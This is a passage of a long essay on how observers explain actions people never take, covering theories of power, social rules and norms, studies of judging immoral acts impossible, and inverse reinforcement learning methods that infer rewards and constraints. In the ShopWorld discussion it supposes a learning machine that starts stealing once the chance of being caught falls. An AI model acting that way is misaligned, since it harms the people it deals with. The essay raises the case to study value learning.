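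Their example was a professor who resolves to attack a college policy at the next faculty meeting and then sits through it in silence. The professor may be afraid of seeming disloyal, expect to be outvoted by everyone, or think the college would shelve any proposal. The first reason belongs under prohibition. The other two are closer to infeasibility, because the professor can speak but can't change the policy. The minutes of the meeting would be the same if the professor had no complaint.

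Bachrach and Baratz used the word "nondecision" for the way powerful people confine politics to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and procedures. Nelson Polsby, who had worked with Dahl in New Haven, thought that nobody could study nondecisions, because for every event there are infinitely many non-events and a researcher has to choose among them. He made an exception for things that residents wanted and failed to get, but not for things that only an outside observer thought they should want.

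Bachrach and Baratz later partly answered this objection. They told researchers to look for grievances, including hidden ones, and to presume that people accept the existing order if there are none. This amounts to inferring that nothing is holding people back because they don't want to act. The inference fails if the existing order is the reason they have no grievances.

Debnam, in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), criticised the concept of nondecisions on other grounds, arguing that it fails to separate covert control from a general bias in how a community works, and that studying ordinary decisions could do everything the concept was meant to do. Covert control and general bias can leave different evidence. A mayor who suppresses a petition may leave letters behind, while a general assumption that petitions are pointless may leave none. Bachrach and Baratz replied in *Power and Its Two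 Faces Revisited* (1975).

By then Steven Lukes had gone further, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), which describes three dimensions of power. The first is winning open disputes, the second is keeping grievances off the agenda, and the third is shaping what people want so that they never form a grievance. The third is the hardest for an observer to detect, because even a perfect record of people's private complaints would not reveal it.

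Elster finds Lukes's account ambiguous. It could mean that rulers deliberately instil convenient wants in their subjects, which Elster doubts they can do, or only that rulers benefit from such wants, which wouldn't explain where the wants come from. Elster thinks people resign themselves because they couldn't bear constant frustration. If so, an observer who finds no manipulator still can't conclude that people would want the same things under a different social order.

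Polsby's worry applies even more strongly to Lukes, since any analyst who disagrees with people about their interests could claim they had been deceived. Lukes's answer was to look for evidence of what people would do if the power over them were weaker, either by comparing similar places or by watching what happens when control loosens.

### A quiet valley

John Gaventa looked for such evidence in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), a study of the Clear Fork Valley, on the border between Kentucky and Tennessee. A British-owned company, the American Association, held most of the valley's land and coal, and most of its residents were poor. Gaventa wanted to know why such inequality had led to so little protest.

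Part of his answer came from comparing the valley at different times over about a century, from independent farming, through the company's takeover and the growth of mining, to the 1970s. In the early 1930s, miners in the area joined a Communist-led union and went on strike, and the mine owners and local officials broke the strike by force. The strike is hard to explain if mountain people are naturally passive.

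Gaventa also compared local miners with members of the same union elsewhere. In 1972 a reformer, Arnold Miller, defeated Tony Boyle for the presidency of the United Mine Workers, but miners in the district that included the valley stayed with Boyle. Miners in every district chose between the same two candidates, so the ballot alone can't explain the difference. Gaventa attributed it to the power local union leaders had over the miners who stayed with Boyle.

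In Gaventa's account, the three dimensions of power build on one another. People who lose every open dispute learn not to start new ones, and eventually they may stop thinking of their situation as something to dispute. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley – Revisited* (2018), Gaventa wrote that in its extreme form this can lead people to accept and even defend an unjust order. This is close to the case of Elster's fox, which stops wanting the grapes it can't reach, except that here other people keep the desired thing out of reach.

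The landowners' hold weakened somewhat in the 1970s, when residents gained outside allies and better information. Activist researchers worked out who owned the land and how unequal the ownership was, and residents used the findings to organise. Two groups that grew out of such work, now called Statewide Organizing for Community eMpowerment and Kentuckians for the Commonwealth, campaigned against destructive mining and unfair taxes and eventually spread across their states. Other residents set up community land trusts so people could have homes on land the companies didn't control.

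This is good evidence that the earlier quiet wasn't simple contentment, but weaker evidence that people had stopped wanting change, because the research and the allies altered several things at once. Some residents may have just learned who owned the land. Others may have been angry for years but afraid of losing their jobs or homes, and felt safer once they were no longer alone. Both groups would have started to protest at about the same time, whether or not anyone's wants had changed.

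Some critics take a lack of protest as consent, so they see the valley's quiet years as evidence that most residents accepted the way things were. The anthropologist and political scientist James Scott made nearly the opposite objection in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). He thought that Gaventa asked why people were quiet and might therefore have missed resistance that they hid from researchers as well as from the company, just as the newcomer on the bench misses students who run across the lawn at midnight. If so, there was less inaction to explain than Gaventa supposed.

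Scott also distinguished a "thick" form of false consciousness, in which people believe the social order is right, from a "thin" form, in which they only think it is inevitable. People who think change is impossible may still want it badly, in which case their inaction comes from a belief about feasibility rather than from disinterest.

Gaventa calls Scott's criticism one of the most useful the book received, but he also sees a risk in looking only for resistance, because small local victories may never add up to larger change. The valley's recent history supports both readings. In 2016 Donald Trump won about 80% of the vote in the four counties the valley crosses, an area that had been strongly Democratic and pro-union decades earlier. Local campaigns against mining companies had multiplied in the meantime. In a 2019 article on the valley, Gaventa argues that outside commentators, preoccupied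 with Trump, overlook this widespread resistance.

*Power and Just Transitions* (Gaventa and Schwartzman, 2026) follows the valley through coal's decline to the present. In 2019 The Nature Conservancy, a large environmental charity, bought nearly all the valley's forest. Three years later, none of the nearby residents interviewed about the project knew of the purchase, and several thought that a Chinese or Japanese company owned the land. Their silence about the sale therefore doesn't show that they approved of it, though an observer could easily have mistaken it for consent.

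### When disinterest is a rival and when it is a product

Whether disinterest competes with the other two explanations depends on what people would have wanted without the rule or barrier. If walkers would have stayed off a field anyway because they dislike wet grass, it is a mistake to say that the ditch around it keeps them off. If they would have liked to cross the field but stopped wanting to because of the ditch, "they don't want to" and "they can't" are both true, and the second explains the first. A rule can have the same effect when people take it so much to heart that they no longer want to break it.

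What people want can also shape the constraints they face. Elster gives the example of couples who marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Students who dislike muddy floors might persuade the university to put a fence round the lawn. The fence keeps people off, but it exists because those students already didn't want anyone to cross.

If the university fills in the ditch, people who had always wanted to cross should start at once. Those who had lost the wish may take longer, since according to Elster a new set of options can either free people from adaptation or lead them to adapt again. An empty lawn in the first week would therefore not show that the ditch had never mattered. A more informative test would compare final-year students, who have lived with the ditch, with first-years, who arrive after it has gone. If only the first-years cross, the ditch may have shaped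 what the older students want, though the older students may also just be in the habit of taking the path. Closing the path for a week would help distinguish these explanations, because students who used it only out of habit would have to choose again, and many might find that they like walking on the grass.

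## Forbidden actions, and how a rule differs from a habit

From the bench, students who take the path out of habit look the same as students who take it because of a ban. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked how a group having a rule differs from many people doing the same thing. He compared a group whose members go to the cinema on Saturday nights with one whose men take off their hats in church. Both groups behave regularly, but only the churchgoers are following a rule.

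Nobody minds if someone skips the cinema, but a man who keeps his hat on in church can expect criticism. The other churchgoers regard breaking the rule as a good reason for that criticism, and at least some of them use the rule as a standard for everybody's conduct, including their own. Hart called this attitude the internal aspect of a rule. It doesn't require strong feelings. Chess players would object to anyone who moved the queen like a knight, but they don't feel compelled to move it correctly.

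Hart argued against John Austin, a nineteenth-century jurist who explained law as the commands of a sovereign whom people habitually obey. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, the book's fifth chapter, Hart concludes that no combination of orders, obedience, habits and threats yields the idea of a rule. *Social Rules at the Foundations of Law*, a set of law lecture slides, reduces Hart's account to two conditions. Most members of a population regularly conform to the rule, and most accept it, meaning that they treat it as a reason to conform and cite it when they criticise others.

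### What an outside observer misses

Someone who only watches people's behavior can see that they conform to a rule, but not how they regard it. Hart imagined an observer who watches a junction and learns that cars nearly always stop when the light turns red. To this observer, a red light is a sign that cars will stop, much as clouds are a sign of rain. The observer misses that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop. Someone who also recorded hostile reactions could predict that other drivers will honk at a driver who runs a red light, but still wouldn't know whether they think the driver did wrong or are just frightened.

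When nobody walks on a lawn, an observer has even less evidence of whether a rule forbids it, because people rarely criticise a breach that hasn't happened. The criticism that distinguishes a rule from a habit therefore becomes harder to observe as people follow the rule more closely.

People may criticise each other for an action even when no rule forbids it. Pedestrians stand back from the kerb before crossing a busy road because it is safer, and a parent can justifiably scold a child for standing too close for the same reason. A student who crosses wet grass in suede shoes may be told by friends that it was stupid. An observer could find out whether the friends objected to walking on the grass or to ruining the shoes by watching how they react when someone crosses in rubber boots.

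Hart's account also leaves out some rules. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out that a vegetarian may believe in a rule against killing animals for food in a society where nearly everyone eats meat. In a postscript published after his death, Hart accepted that his account covers only rules that depend on a shared practice, and doesn't explain moral convictions. Perry's doctoral thesis, *Rules, Reasons, and Acceptance* (2012), finds serious problems with this "practice theory" and proposes an "acceptance theory" instead.

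### Norms, customs and convictions

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defined a social norm more exactly in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). A norm exists in a population if enough people know of a rule and prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they should follow it too. In some cases they also believe that others may punish them if they don't.

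Because the preference is conditional, Bicchieri can separate social norms from other regular behaviour. People follow a custom because it suits each of them, whatever the others do. They follow a descriptive norm, such as a fashion, because they want to do what others do, but they don't care whether others think they should. Someone with a moral conviction follows a rule regardless of what others do or think.

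Suppose all the walkers would enjoy the shortcut if nothing put them off. The four patterns then predict different responses to three changes.

| Why the walker keeps to the path | The grass dries out | Others start crossing | Others keep to the path but say they wouldn't mind a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom: wet grass ruins shoes | Crosses | Stays | Stays |
| Descriptive norm: goes where others go | Stays | Crosses | Stays |
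| Social norm: others stay off and think everyone should | Stays | Crosses | Crosses |
| Moral conviction: the lawn is an old burial ground | Stays | Stays | Stays |

The custom and the descriptive norm are forms of disinterest, while the social norm and the moral conviction are prohibitions.

Seeing others break a social norm may be enough to end it, even if those people still say that breaking it is wrong. In a 2009 experiment in which people divided money with a stranger, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao told participants what others had done and what others thought was right. When the two conflicted, participants mostly followed what others had done.

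A social norm can also survive without anyone's support. Each of the thousand walkers may be happy for people to cross but believe that the other 999 would disapprove. Because nobody crosses, nobody learns that the others wouldn't mind. Bicchieri later developed survey methods to measure such beliefs.

Conventions and moral convictions are harder to separate in practice than in the table. *Differentiating "could" from "should"* (Shtulman and Phillips, 2018) describes a 1988 study in which Marie Tisak and Elliot Turiel asked fifth graders about wearing pyjamas to school. Half thought it would be wrong even if the principal expressly allowed it. These children treated a dress code as if it didn't depend on anyone's approval, so their behaviour might not change if the school dropped the code.

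### A price on the act, or a refusal to weigh it

A ban on walking on the grass can work because people fear the penalty or because they are willing to obey the rule. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1897 that anyone who wants to understand the law should think like a "bad man", who cares only about the penalties and so treats a fine as a price. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that there is also the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires and wants to know what it is.

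The puzzled man's attitude is close to what the philosopher Joseph Raz called following an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In an example from Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Ann hears late one evening about an investment she must accept or refuse before midnight. She refuses because she doesn't make important decisions when she is tired. She isn't claiming that the investment is bad, and a better offer wouldn't change her answer. An exclusionary reason rules out acting on other reasons but still allows thinking about them, so a soldier can believe an order is foolish and treat that belief as irrelevant to whether to obey.

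Robert Nozick's "side constraints", from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), also rule acts out instead of counting as reasons to be weighed against them. Nozick contrasted a constraint against violating rights with the goal of minimising violations. Suppose a student could stop five others from crossing the lawn by running across it to shut a gate. A student whose goal is to minimise crossings would run across, because one crossing prevents five, but a student who treats the ban as a side constraint would not.

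The logistic formula shows what happens as the temptation grows. Let t be how strongly walkers would prefer crossing to going round if there were no ban, in the same units as d. Suppose the prospect of a fine adds 12 units of distaste for crossing. The net distaste is then d = 12 − t.

| Temptation, t | Crossings to expect among 1,000 if the ban is a price of 12 | Crossings if every walker excludes crossing |
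|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 7 | 6.7 | 0 |
| 10 | 119 | 0 |
| 12 | 500 | 0 |
| 14 | 881 | 0 |

At a temptation of 2, an observer would almost certainly see an empty lawn under either kind of ban. At 10, the two kinds would look completely different. But a higher penalty could always explain an empty lawn. If the lawn stays empty with 1,000 walkers, the net distaste (penalty minus temptation) must be at least about 5.8. At a temptation of 14, the penalty would therefore have to be at least about 19.8, and a greater temptation would raise that minimum.

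Few rules exclude every reason for breaking them. Raz allowed that a rule may exclude some reasons and not others, and Nozick left open whether people may violate a constraint to prevent a catastrophe. A student who wouldn't cross the lawn for any amount of money may run across it to help someone who has collapsed. This student considers the kind of reason, whereas someone who only weighs the penalty for crossing against the benefit will cross for anything valuable enough.

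The Greek historian Herodotus describes a test of this sort. The Persian king Darius asked some Greeks how much money they would take to eat their dead fathers, and they said no amount would be enough. He then asked the Callatiae, an Indian people who did eat their dead parents, what they would take to burn them, as the Greeks did. They begged him not to say such things. Each people practised what the other refused to do, so both acts were physically possible. Their answers suggest that they had ruled the acts out, though overwhelming disgust would explain the answers too, and nobody had to turn down real money.

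### When people say they can't

The Greeks might well have said that they *couldn't* eat their fathers. In his essay *Moral Incapacity* (1993), the philosopher Bernard Williams took such statements seriously. Suppose nobody in a town digs up graves to steal jewellery, and one resident, who has a spade and enough time, says "I couldn't do that." The resident could dig up a grave without realising that it was one, but not knowingly, whereas a person who can't jump ten metres can't do it even by accident.

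Williams also distinguished moral incapacity from squeamishness. A squeamish person may decide to open a coffin and then faint. Someone with a moral incapacity concludes "I can't" by thinking about what to do. In Williams's view, reaching that conclusion is both a decision and a discovery about one's own character.

Harry Frankfurt described a similar limit, which he called volitional necessity, in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982). His example was Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to take back his teachings. Luther was physically able to recant, but he couldn't bring himself to want to and had no wish to become someone who could. An addict may be equally unable to choose differently, yet hate the craving and wish it gone.

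Volitional necessity doesn't always involve a rule. In a later essay, Frankfurt imagined a mother who decides after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. When the time comes, she finds she can't. No rule forbids the adoption, and she still thinks it would be best.

Neither the resident's case nor the mother's is one of infeasibility as defined here, since the act is available to both and both have considered it. The resident's case is prohibition, because a moral rule explains the refusal. The mother's is closest to disinterest, though the word is far too weak for what she feels. More money or better tools wouldn't change what either does, and legalising grave robbery wouldn't change the resident's mind. Observers should still be careful with the word "couldn't", because people also use it to mean "wouldn't", and some who say it give in under enough pressure.

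In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Williams described a more extreme case, in which a person finds some acts so unthinkable that they don't consider them. In such a case, a rule removes the act from the person's consideration set, so the act is both prohibited and infeasible. If the university lifted a ban of this kind, people might keep avoiding the grass for some time because crossing it still wouldn't occur to them.

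### Judging wrong acts impossible

Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, tested whether people treat wrong acts as impossible. Participants recruited online read short stories about people with a problem and judged whether various solutions were possible. In an example that Phillips (2017) gave on a research blog, Josh's car breaks down on the way to the airport. The proposed solutions are hailing a taxi (ordinary), banging on the car to fix it (unlikely to work), teleporting (physically impossible), sneaking onto public transport (immoral) and selling the car in exchange for a lift (irrational).

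There were 144 such acts. Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the others had to wait at least that long. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017), participants who had time to think called a quarter of the immoral acts impossible, and those in a hurry called as many as half impossible. Phillips (2017), in *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, reports almost 40% for hurried judgments of immoral and irrational acts, and no real difference for ordinary acts.

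Phillips and Cushman found a similar pattern when they asked what someone "could", "might" or "may" do. They also asked participants whether a character had been forced to act, and the answers matched other people's hurried judgments of what was possible better than judgments made after reflection. So when people say that somebody "had no choice", they may be leaving out alternatives that were available but wrong.

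Cushman suggested to the Harvard Gazette that treating wrong acts as impossible may help people resist them, because admitting that an act is possible can make it tempting. It may also save effort. In *How we know what not to think*, a review of research on how people select options, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) concluded that, by default, people consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable.

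Two later studies replicated the main result. One of them, *The moral landscape of war* (Watkins and Brandt, 2019), was a registered report, a study whose plan a journal accepts before the researchers collect data. The effect varied with how immoral the acts were, which included killing a person and torturing a child. It did not change as predicted in stories about war, where killing enemy combatants is permissible.

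In *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, Acierno, Mischel and Phillips (2022) asked 192 people to judge whether 240 acts were possible, again either quickly or with time to think. In one story, Emily discovers that the cake she baked for her son's class contains nuts, to which one child is allergic. Her options include lying about the nuts and zapping them out of the cake. Participants who answered quickly were again more likely to call immoral and irrational acts impossible.

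Guessing and a general tendency to say no don't seem to fully explain how hurrying changed people's answers. Guessing would push every average towards the middle, and some averages did move that way, since hurried participants were also more willing to call physically impossible acts possible. But guessing should also have weakened the correlations between different kinds of judgment, and Acierno and colleagues found that they grew stronger. They asked 584 other people five moral questions about the same acts, such as whether an act was acceptable and whether someone should do it. For immoral acts, the average correlation between answers to different questions was 0.83 when people hurried and 0.23 when they took their time. A general tendency to say no wouldn't explain why hurrying affected some kinds of act and not others.

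Hurried participants were also more likely to judge improbable, irrational and physically impossible acts impermissible. People may therefore mistake a wrong act for one they can't do, or an act nobody does for a wrong one.

These experiments don't show that forbidden acts fail to come to mind. The researchers named each act, so participants had to consider it, and participants judged what a character in a story could do instead of choosing for themselves. "Possible" is also ambiguous. Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025), in *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, point out that adults who had time to reflect still called immoral acts impossible more than 25% of the time, which suggests that some thought the question was about what is allowed.

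### Children who say that nobody can lie

Young children make the same mistake without being hurried. Shtulman and Phillips interviewed 80 children aged 3 to 10 and 101 adults about eight problems. In one, a girl called Melissa doesn't want to leave her mother and go to school. The solutions included snapping her fingers to make it Saturday and lying to her mother that the school is closed. For half the problems, participants judged whether each solution could happen in real life, and for the other half whether it was okay to do.

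A second study, of 74 children and 78 adults, used the same stories but asked whether each solution would take magic and whether the person could get punished for it.

| Answer | Ages 3 to 5 | Ages 6 to 10 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| An immoral act couldn't happen | 47% | 11% | 4% |
| A physically impossible act couldn't happen | 69% | 86% | 98% |
| An immoral act would take magic | 25% | 9% | 4% |
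| A person could get punished for a physically impossible act | 35% | 33% | 5% |

Shtulman and Phillips think that young children start by sorting events into those that can happen and those that can't, and only later learn to identify what prevents an event from happening. If they are right, people have to learn to distinguish prohibition, disinterest and infeasibility as explanations for an action someone never takes.

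The results on magic are weaker evidence than they seem, because the youngest children also thought that some ordinary events would take magic. Their average score for ordinary events was 0.38 on a scale where "a little magic" counts as 1 and "a lot" as 2, so they must have answered "magic" between 19% and 38% of the time. The 25% for immoral acts falls within that range. The answers about what could happen are better evidence. By the same calculation, the youngest children said that at most 25% of ordinary events could not happen, compared with 47% of immoral ones.

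Children may also take "could" to mean "may", as in "you can't hit your sister". Pabla and colleagues tested this with 159 children aged 4 to 7. They asked some whether a person could do things such as cheat in a game or rip up someone's drawing, and others whether anyone had ever done them. The second question can't be about permission, but children answered both in much the same way. Just before their fifth birthday, children mostly denied that immoral acts could happen or had happened, but from about six years and four months, they mostly accepted that such acts could happen and had happened.

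Children were slightly more willing to say that someone had done an immoral act than that someone could do one. This is illogical, but it would be expected if a few children took "could" to mean "may". The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). In a second experiment, 61 children aged 5 to 7 heard that somebody claimed to have done each act, and were asked whether the claim could be true. For the immoral acts, they said yes about half the time. The ambiguity of "could" therefore explains at most part of the children's denials. Pabla and colleagues didn't ask adults the new questions, so the ambiguity could still explain more of the adult results.

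Young children themselves lie and cheat, so they have first-hand evidence that people can do these things. Pabla and colleagues suggest that a question about people in general may not prompt children to search their memories, and that asking "have you ever?" might get a different answer.

Culture seems to matter as well as age. Pabla and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Nadia Chernyak and others, who asked children aged 4 to 11 in the United States and Nepal whether somebody who normally follows social rules could choose to break one, for example by saying something mean to a friend. Younger American children often said no, while older ones said yes. In Nepal, children of all ages often said no.

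## How machines infer rewards and constraints from demonstrations

Children seem to learn only gradually to tell what prevents an action, but engineers who build machines that learn from human behaviour must choose in advance a rule for interpreting actions that never appear in the data. Older methods treat every missing action as unrewarding. A newer family of methods treats some missing actions as evidence of a limit on what people can or may do.

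### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a reward function, and the machine finds a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and acts. The engineer Rudolf Kalman posed an early form of the problem in 1964, and Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng brought it into reinforcement learning around 2000.

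Infinitely many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. The simplest gives every act a reward of zero. No route to the lecture halls is then worth more than any other, so the newcomer's thousand walkers are all behaving optimally by going round the lawn. Other reward functions are harder to spot. For example, adding a bonus for reaching the library steps and removing it when the walker leaves them changes the scores without changing the best route.

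Many programs rule out the all-zero answer with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method that Brian Ziebart and others published in 2008. It extends the logistic formula to whole journeys by making the probability that someone takes a path proportional to e raised to the power of the path's total reward. Under this model, people take better paths more often but still sometimes take worse ones. If all rewards were zero, walkers would use every route equally often, so the all-zero answer doesn't fit demonstrations that favor some routes.

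But a program that assumes every route is open can explain an unused route only by giving it a very low reward, like the analyst who concluded that walkers hated a bridge they had never heard of.

### What nobody demonstrates

In 2016, Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark suggested inverse reinforcement learning as a way to give AI systems human values. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, replied that it was not enough on its own. A program that learns by watching people can't control what it sees, and people avoid some situations altogether. Arnold and colleagues argued that this is exactly why people have norms. A machine that learned by trial and error might have to stab someone to find out that stabbing is bad, but a norm against stabbing would make that unnecessary.

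The more closely people follow a norm, the less their behaviour reveals about the actions it rules out. Even a complete record of correct behaviour would leave out the reasons for it. Arnold and colleagues wrote that a program with such a record "might know what to do, but not why to do it".

They also worried about bad examples, which they illustrated with a simulated shop called ShopWorld. An agent enters with $50 and finds a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to it. It can pick the trinket up, put it down, pay for it or leave. Each step in the shop reduces its reward by 0.1, and being caught stealing reduces it by 100. Ignoring the small penalty for time, buying is worth 60 − 30 = 30, and stealing is worth 60 − 100q, where q is the chance of being caught. When q is below 30%, stealing is worth more, so an ordinary reinforcement learner will end up stealing, and a machine that learns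 from its behaviour will steal too. If every agent in the shop steals, nobody pays, and inverse reinforcement learning would infer that paying is unappealing.

Suppose that q, the chance of being caught, is 40% and that everyone in the demonstrations pays because they think stealing is wrong. A reward function that includes only the item's $60 value, its $30 price and the penalty of 100 would also lead a machine to pay, because at that risk stealing is worth 20 and buying is worth 30. If the security camera then breaks and q falls to 5%, stealing is worth 55, so the machine starts to steal while the customers go on paying.

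Arnold and colleagues also objected that some norms depend on what happened earlier. A standard reward function scores each act in each situation, and an agent can always maximise it by fixing one act for each situation. They constructed a case in which the right act in one situation alternates depending on how the agent got there, so any fixed choice breaks a norm half the time. Similarly, stepping up to the counter is fine for someone who has waited in the queue but rude for someone who has just arrived, even if both are standing in the same spot. A programmer can fix this by adding the relevant history to the description of each situation, but somebody has to decide which history is relevant, because inverse reinforcement learning doesn't determine this.

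An earlier proposal was to write norms in a logical language and have the machine maximise its reward only among the acts that best satisfy them. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) showed how a program could learn from someone's behaviour how much weight they give to each of several conflicting norms. The programmer supplies the norms, so the program never has to infer that something is forbidden. In the paper's test, on a grid of nine cells, a goal and a ban had the same form, since one norm required the agent always to be in a good cell and the other required it never to be in a bad one.

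The method has an unusually explicit rule for missing acts. It classifies an act as permissible if the person performed it in that situation or has never been in that situation. If a walker stands at the edge of the dry lawn and takes the path out of habit, the rule therefore classifies crossing the lawn as impermissible. Treating every act as permissible in unvisited situations has little effect, because the method leaves situations that nobody entered out of its calculation of the weights.

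### Looking for well-paid paths that are missing

In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Scobee and Sastry took the reward as known and asked what constraint would explain why people pass up high-reward paths. Glen Chou and others had reasoned in the same way in 2018 that if someone could have gained more reward by going through a certain place and didn't, something must have stopped them. This reasoning takes the wish to act for granted, so inaction is evidence of an obstacle rather than of disinterest.

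Scobee and Sastry's method works as follows:

1. Describe the situations, acts and rewards as if there were no hidden limits.
2. Use the maximum entropy formula to work out how probable each path would be.
3. List the candidate constraints, each of which excludes a single place, act or feature of the environment, and add up the probability of all the paths that each one would rule out.
4. Discard any candidate that would rule out a path somebody took, and adopt the remaining candidate with the highest total.
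5. Recalculate the probabilities and repeat, stopping when a further constraint would hardly improve the fit.

Probabilities must add up to 1, so ruling out a path raises the probability of the remaining paths, including those people took. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any recorded path. Without a restriction on the candidate constraints and a rule for when to stop adding them, the best explanation would always be that everything people didn't do is forbidden.

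Scobee and Sastry define constraints as behaviours that a model allows but that would be "infeasible or prohibited" in the real system. Their example is a general model of cars, with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². One car never goes above 100 km/h, because of a speed limit, and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s², because its engine is too weak. The method treats both limits as the same kind of constraint. This does no harm while the machine drives the same car on the same road. If the car got a stronger engine, the machine could safely accelerate harder but should still keep to 100 km/h.

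In a simulation on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, the method found several hidden constraints but missed one against moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so hardly any sensible path would have used that move, and its absence needed no explanation. Similarly, of the eight combinations in the lawn table, the method can detect a ban or a ditch only in those where people would rather cross, because otherwise they would stay off the lawn anyway.

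Scobee and Sastry then tried the method on 16 volunteers, who walked from a fixed start to a fixed goal with an obstacle on the floor between them. They divided the floor into one-foot squares. They had already used recordings of people walking the same course without the obstacle to learn a reward function, which amounted to a preference for short routes. From the walks around the obstacle, the method correctly placed constraints in the middle of the floor. It marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered, but enough to make visits to the rest unlikely. It also marked three squares that had nothing on them.

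The walks without the obstacle are the strongest part of this experiment because they provide evidence that people would have gone through the middle of the floor if nothing had been there, which the researchers would otherwise have had to assume. However, the method would have produced the same map if the researchers had replaced the obstacle with a strip of tape and asked the volunteers not to cross it, provided they all complied and walked the same routes.

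The method also requires that nobody in the data ever violates a constraint. If one person walked across the lawn, the constraint would be ruled out, even if thousands had gone round. This requirement suits ditches better than bans, because people can break a ban. A rare crossing would help to tell the two apart, since it proves that at least one person could get across, but the method drops both explanations. Scobee and Sastry hoped that later work would relax the requirement.

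### Ten walkers and three routes

A small example shows how much the inference depends on knowing the reward. Suppose three routes lead from the library to the lecture halls. Route A goes straight across the lawn and has a reward of 3, route B follows the path and has a reward of 2, and route C goes the long way round by road and has a reward of 0. All ten walkers in the data take B.

If all three routes are open, each walker takes B with probability e²/(e³ + e² + e⁰), or about 0.26. The likelihood of the whole record is this probability to the tenth power. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way, with a route removed from the sum or its reward changed.

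| Explanation | Chance that one walker takes B | Likelihood of ten walks by B |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.260 | 0.0000014 |
| A wall blocks A | 0.881 | 0.281 |
| Everyone obeys a ban on A | 0.881 | 0.281 |
| A is open and allowed, but worth −5 | 0.880 | 0.279 |
| A and C are both off limits | 1 | 1 |

Excluding A makes the record about 200,000 times as probable as it is with no constraint. The wall and the ban fit the record equally well, because each removes A from the sum. A strong dislike fits almost as well. If the analyst starts with even odds between an exclusion and a reward of −5, the ten walks shift the odds to about 50.2 to 49.8 in favor of the exclusion. A reward of −10 would remove most of the remaining difference.

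The ten walks therefore don't show that A is off limits. The analyst ruled out dislike by assuming, before looking at the data, that A is worth 3. An analyst who scored the routes by walking time, without knowing that the grass is always wet, would report a constraint on a lawn that people merely dislike. Knowing the true reward would correct that error, but it wouldn't help distinguish the wall from the ban, since A is worth 3 in both cases.

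The last row shows why the method needs a stopping rule. Excluding C as well raises the likelihood to 1, although nobody had much reason to take C anyway. Scobee and Sastry measure each improvement by the fall in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the predicted frequencies of the paths are from the observed ones. Excluding A lowers it by 1.22, and then excluding C lowers it by another 0.13. With the threshold of 0.1 used in their experiments, the method would exclude C, the slow road, too. With a threshold of 0.5, it would stop after A. The divergence doesn't depend on the number of walkers, so the result would be the same for three as for 3,000, even though it is unremarkable for three people to all ignore a slow road and would be very surprising for 3,000 to do so.

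Most later methods replace the one-off calculation with a loop, as described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024). A program finds the best behaviour under its current constraints, compares this with the demonstrations and marks the places where only it goes as off limits. It repeats this until its behaviour matches the demonstrators'. According to the survey, many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so researchers usually assume observable rewards to make the constraints identifiable. That assumption is reasonable for a robot whose owner set its task, but much less so for moral conduct, where a large part of the observer's aim is to find out what people would want if there were no rules.

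### When a limit looks like a lower reward

In the three-route example, a dislike is nearly equivalent to an exclusion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact equivalence for a broader kind of limit, which caps how much of some quantity a person may accumulate on average. Someone who maximises reward within such a cap behaves exactly like someone with no cap who maximises the same reward minus a penalty for each unit of that quantity.

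The result holds if the caps leave some slack and the model contains a term that makes one way of acting uniquely best (a strictly convex regulariser). The noise in the maximum entropy formula provides such a term.

Their simplest example has two acts, which here can be crossing the lawn and keeping to the path. Suppose that the university wants to spare the grass, so it lets each student cross on at most three walks in four. For a certain student, crossing is worth 2 and the path is worth 0. Under the logistic formula, this student would cross on 88% of walks without the cap. The cap lowers this to 75%. A student who faces no cap, but to whom crossing is worth only about 1.1, would also cross on 75% of walks, so the cap has the same effect as reducing the value of crossing by about 0.9.

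A machine that knew nothing of the cap could use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to estimate that crossing is worth 1.1, and it would correctly predict how often the student crosses while the cap is in place. If the university lifted the cap, the student would cross on 88% of walks, but the machine would still predict 75%. Its estimate could be much further from the true value, because a student to whom crossing is worth 10 would also cross on 75% of walks under the cap. The record therefore shows only that crossing is worth at least 1.1.

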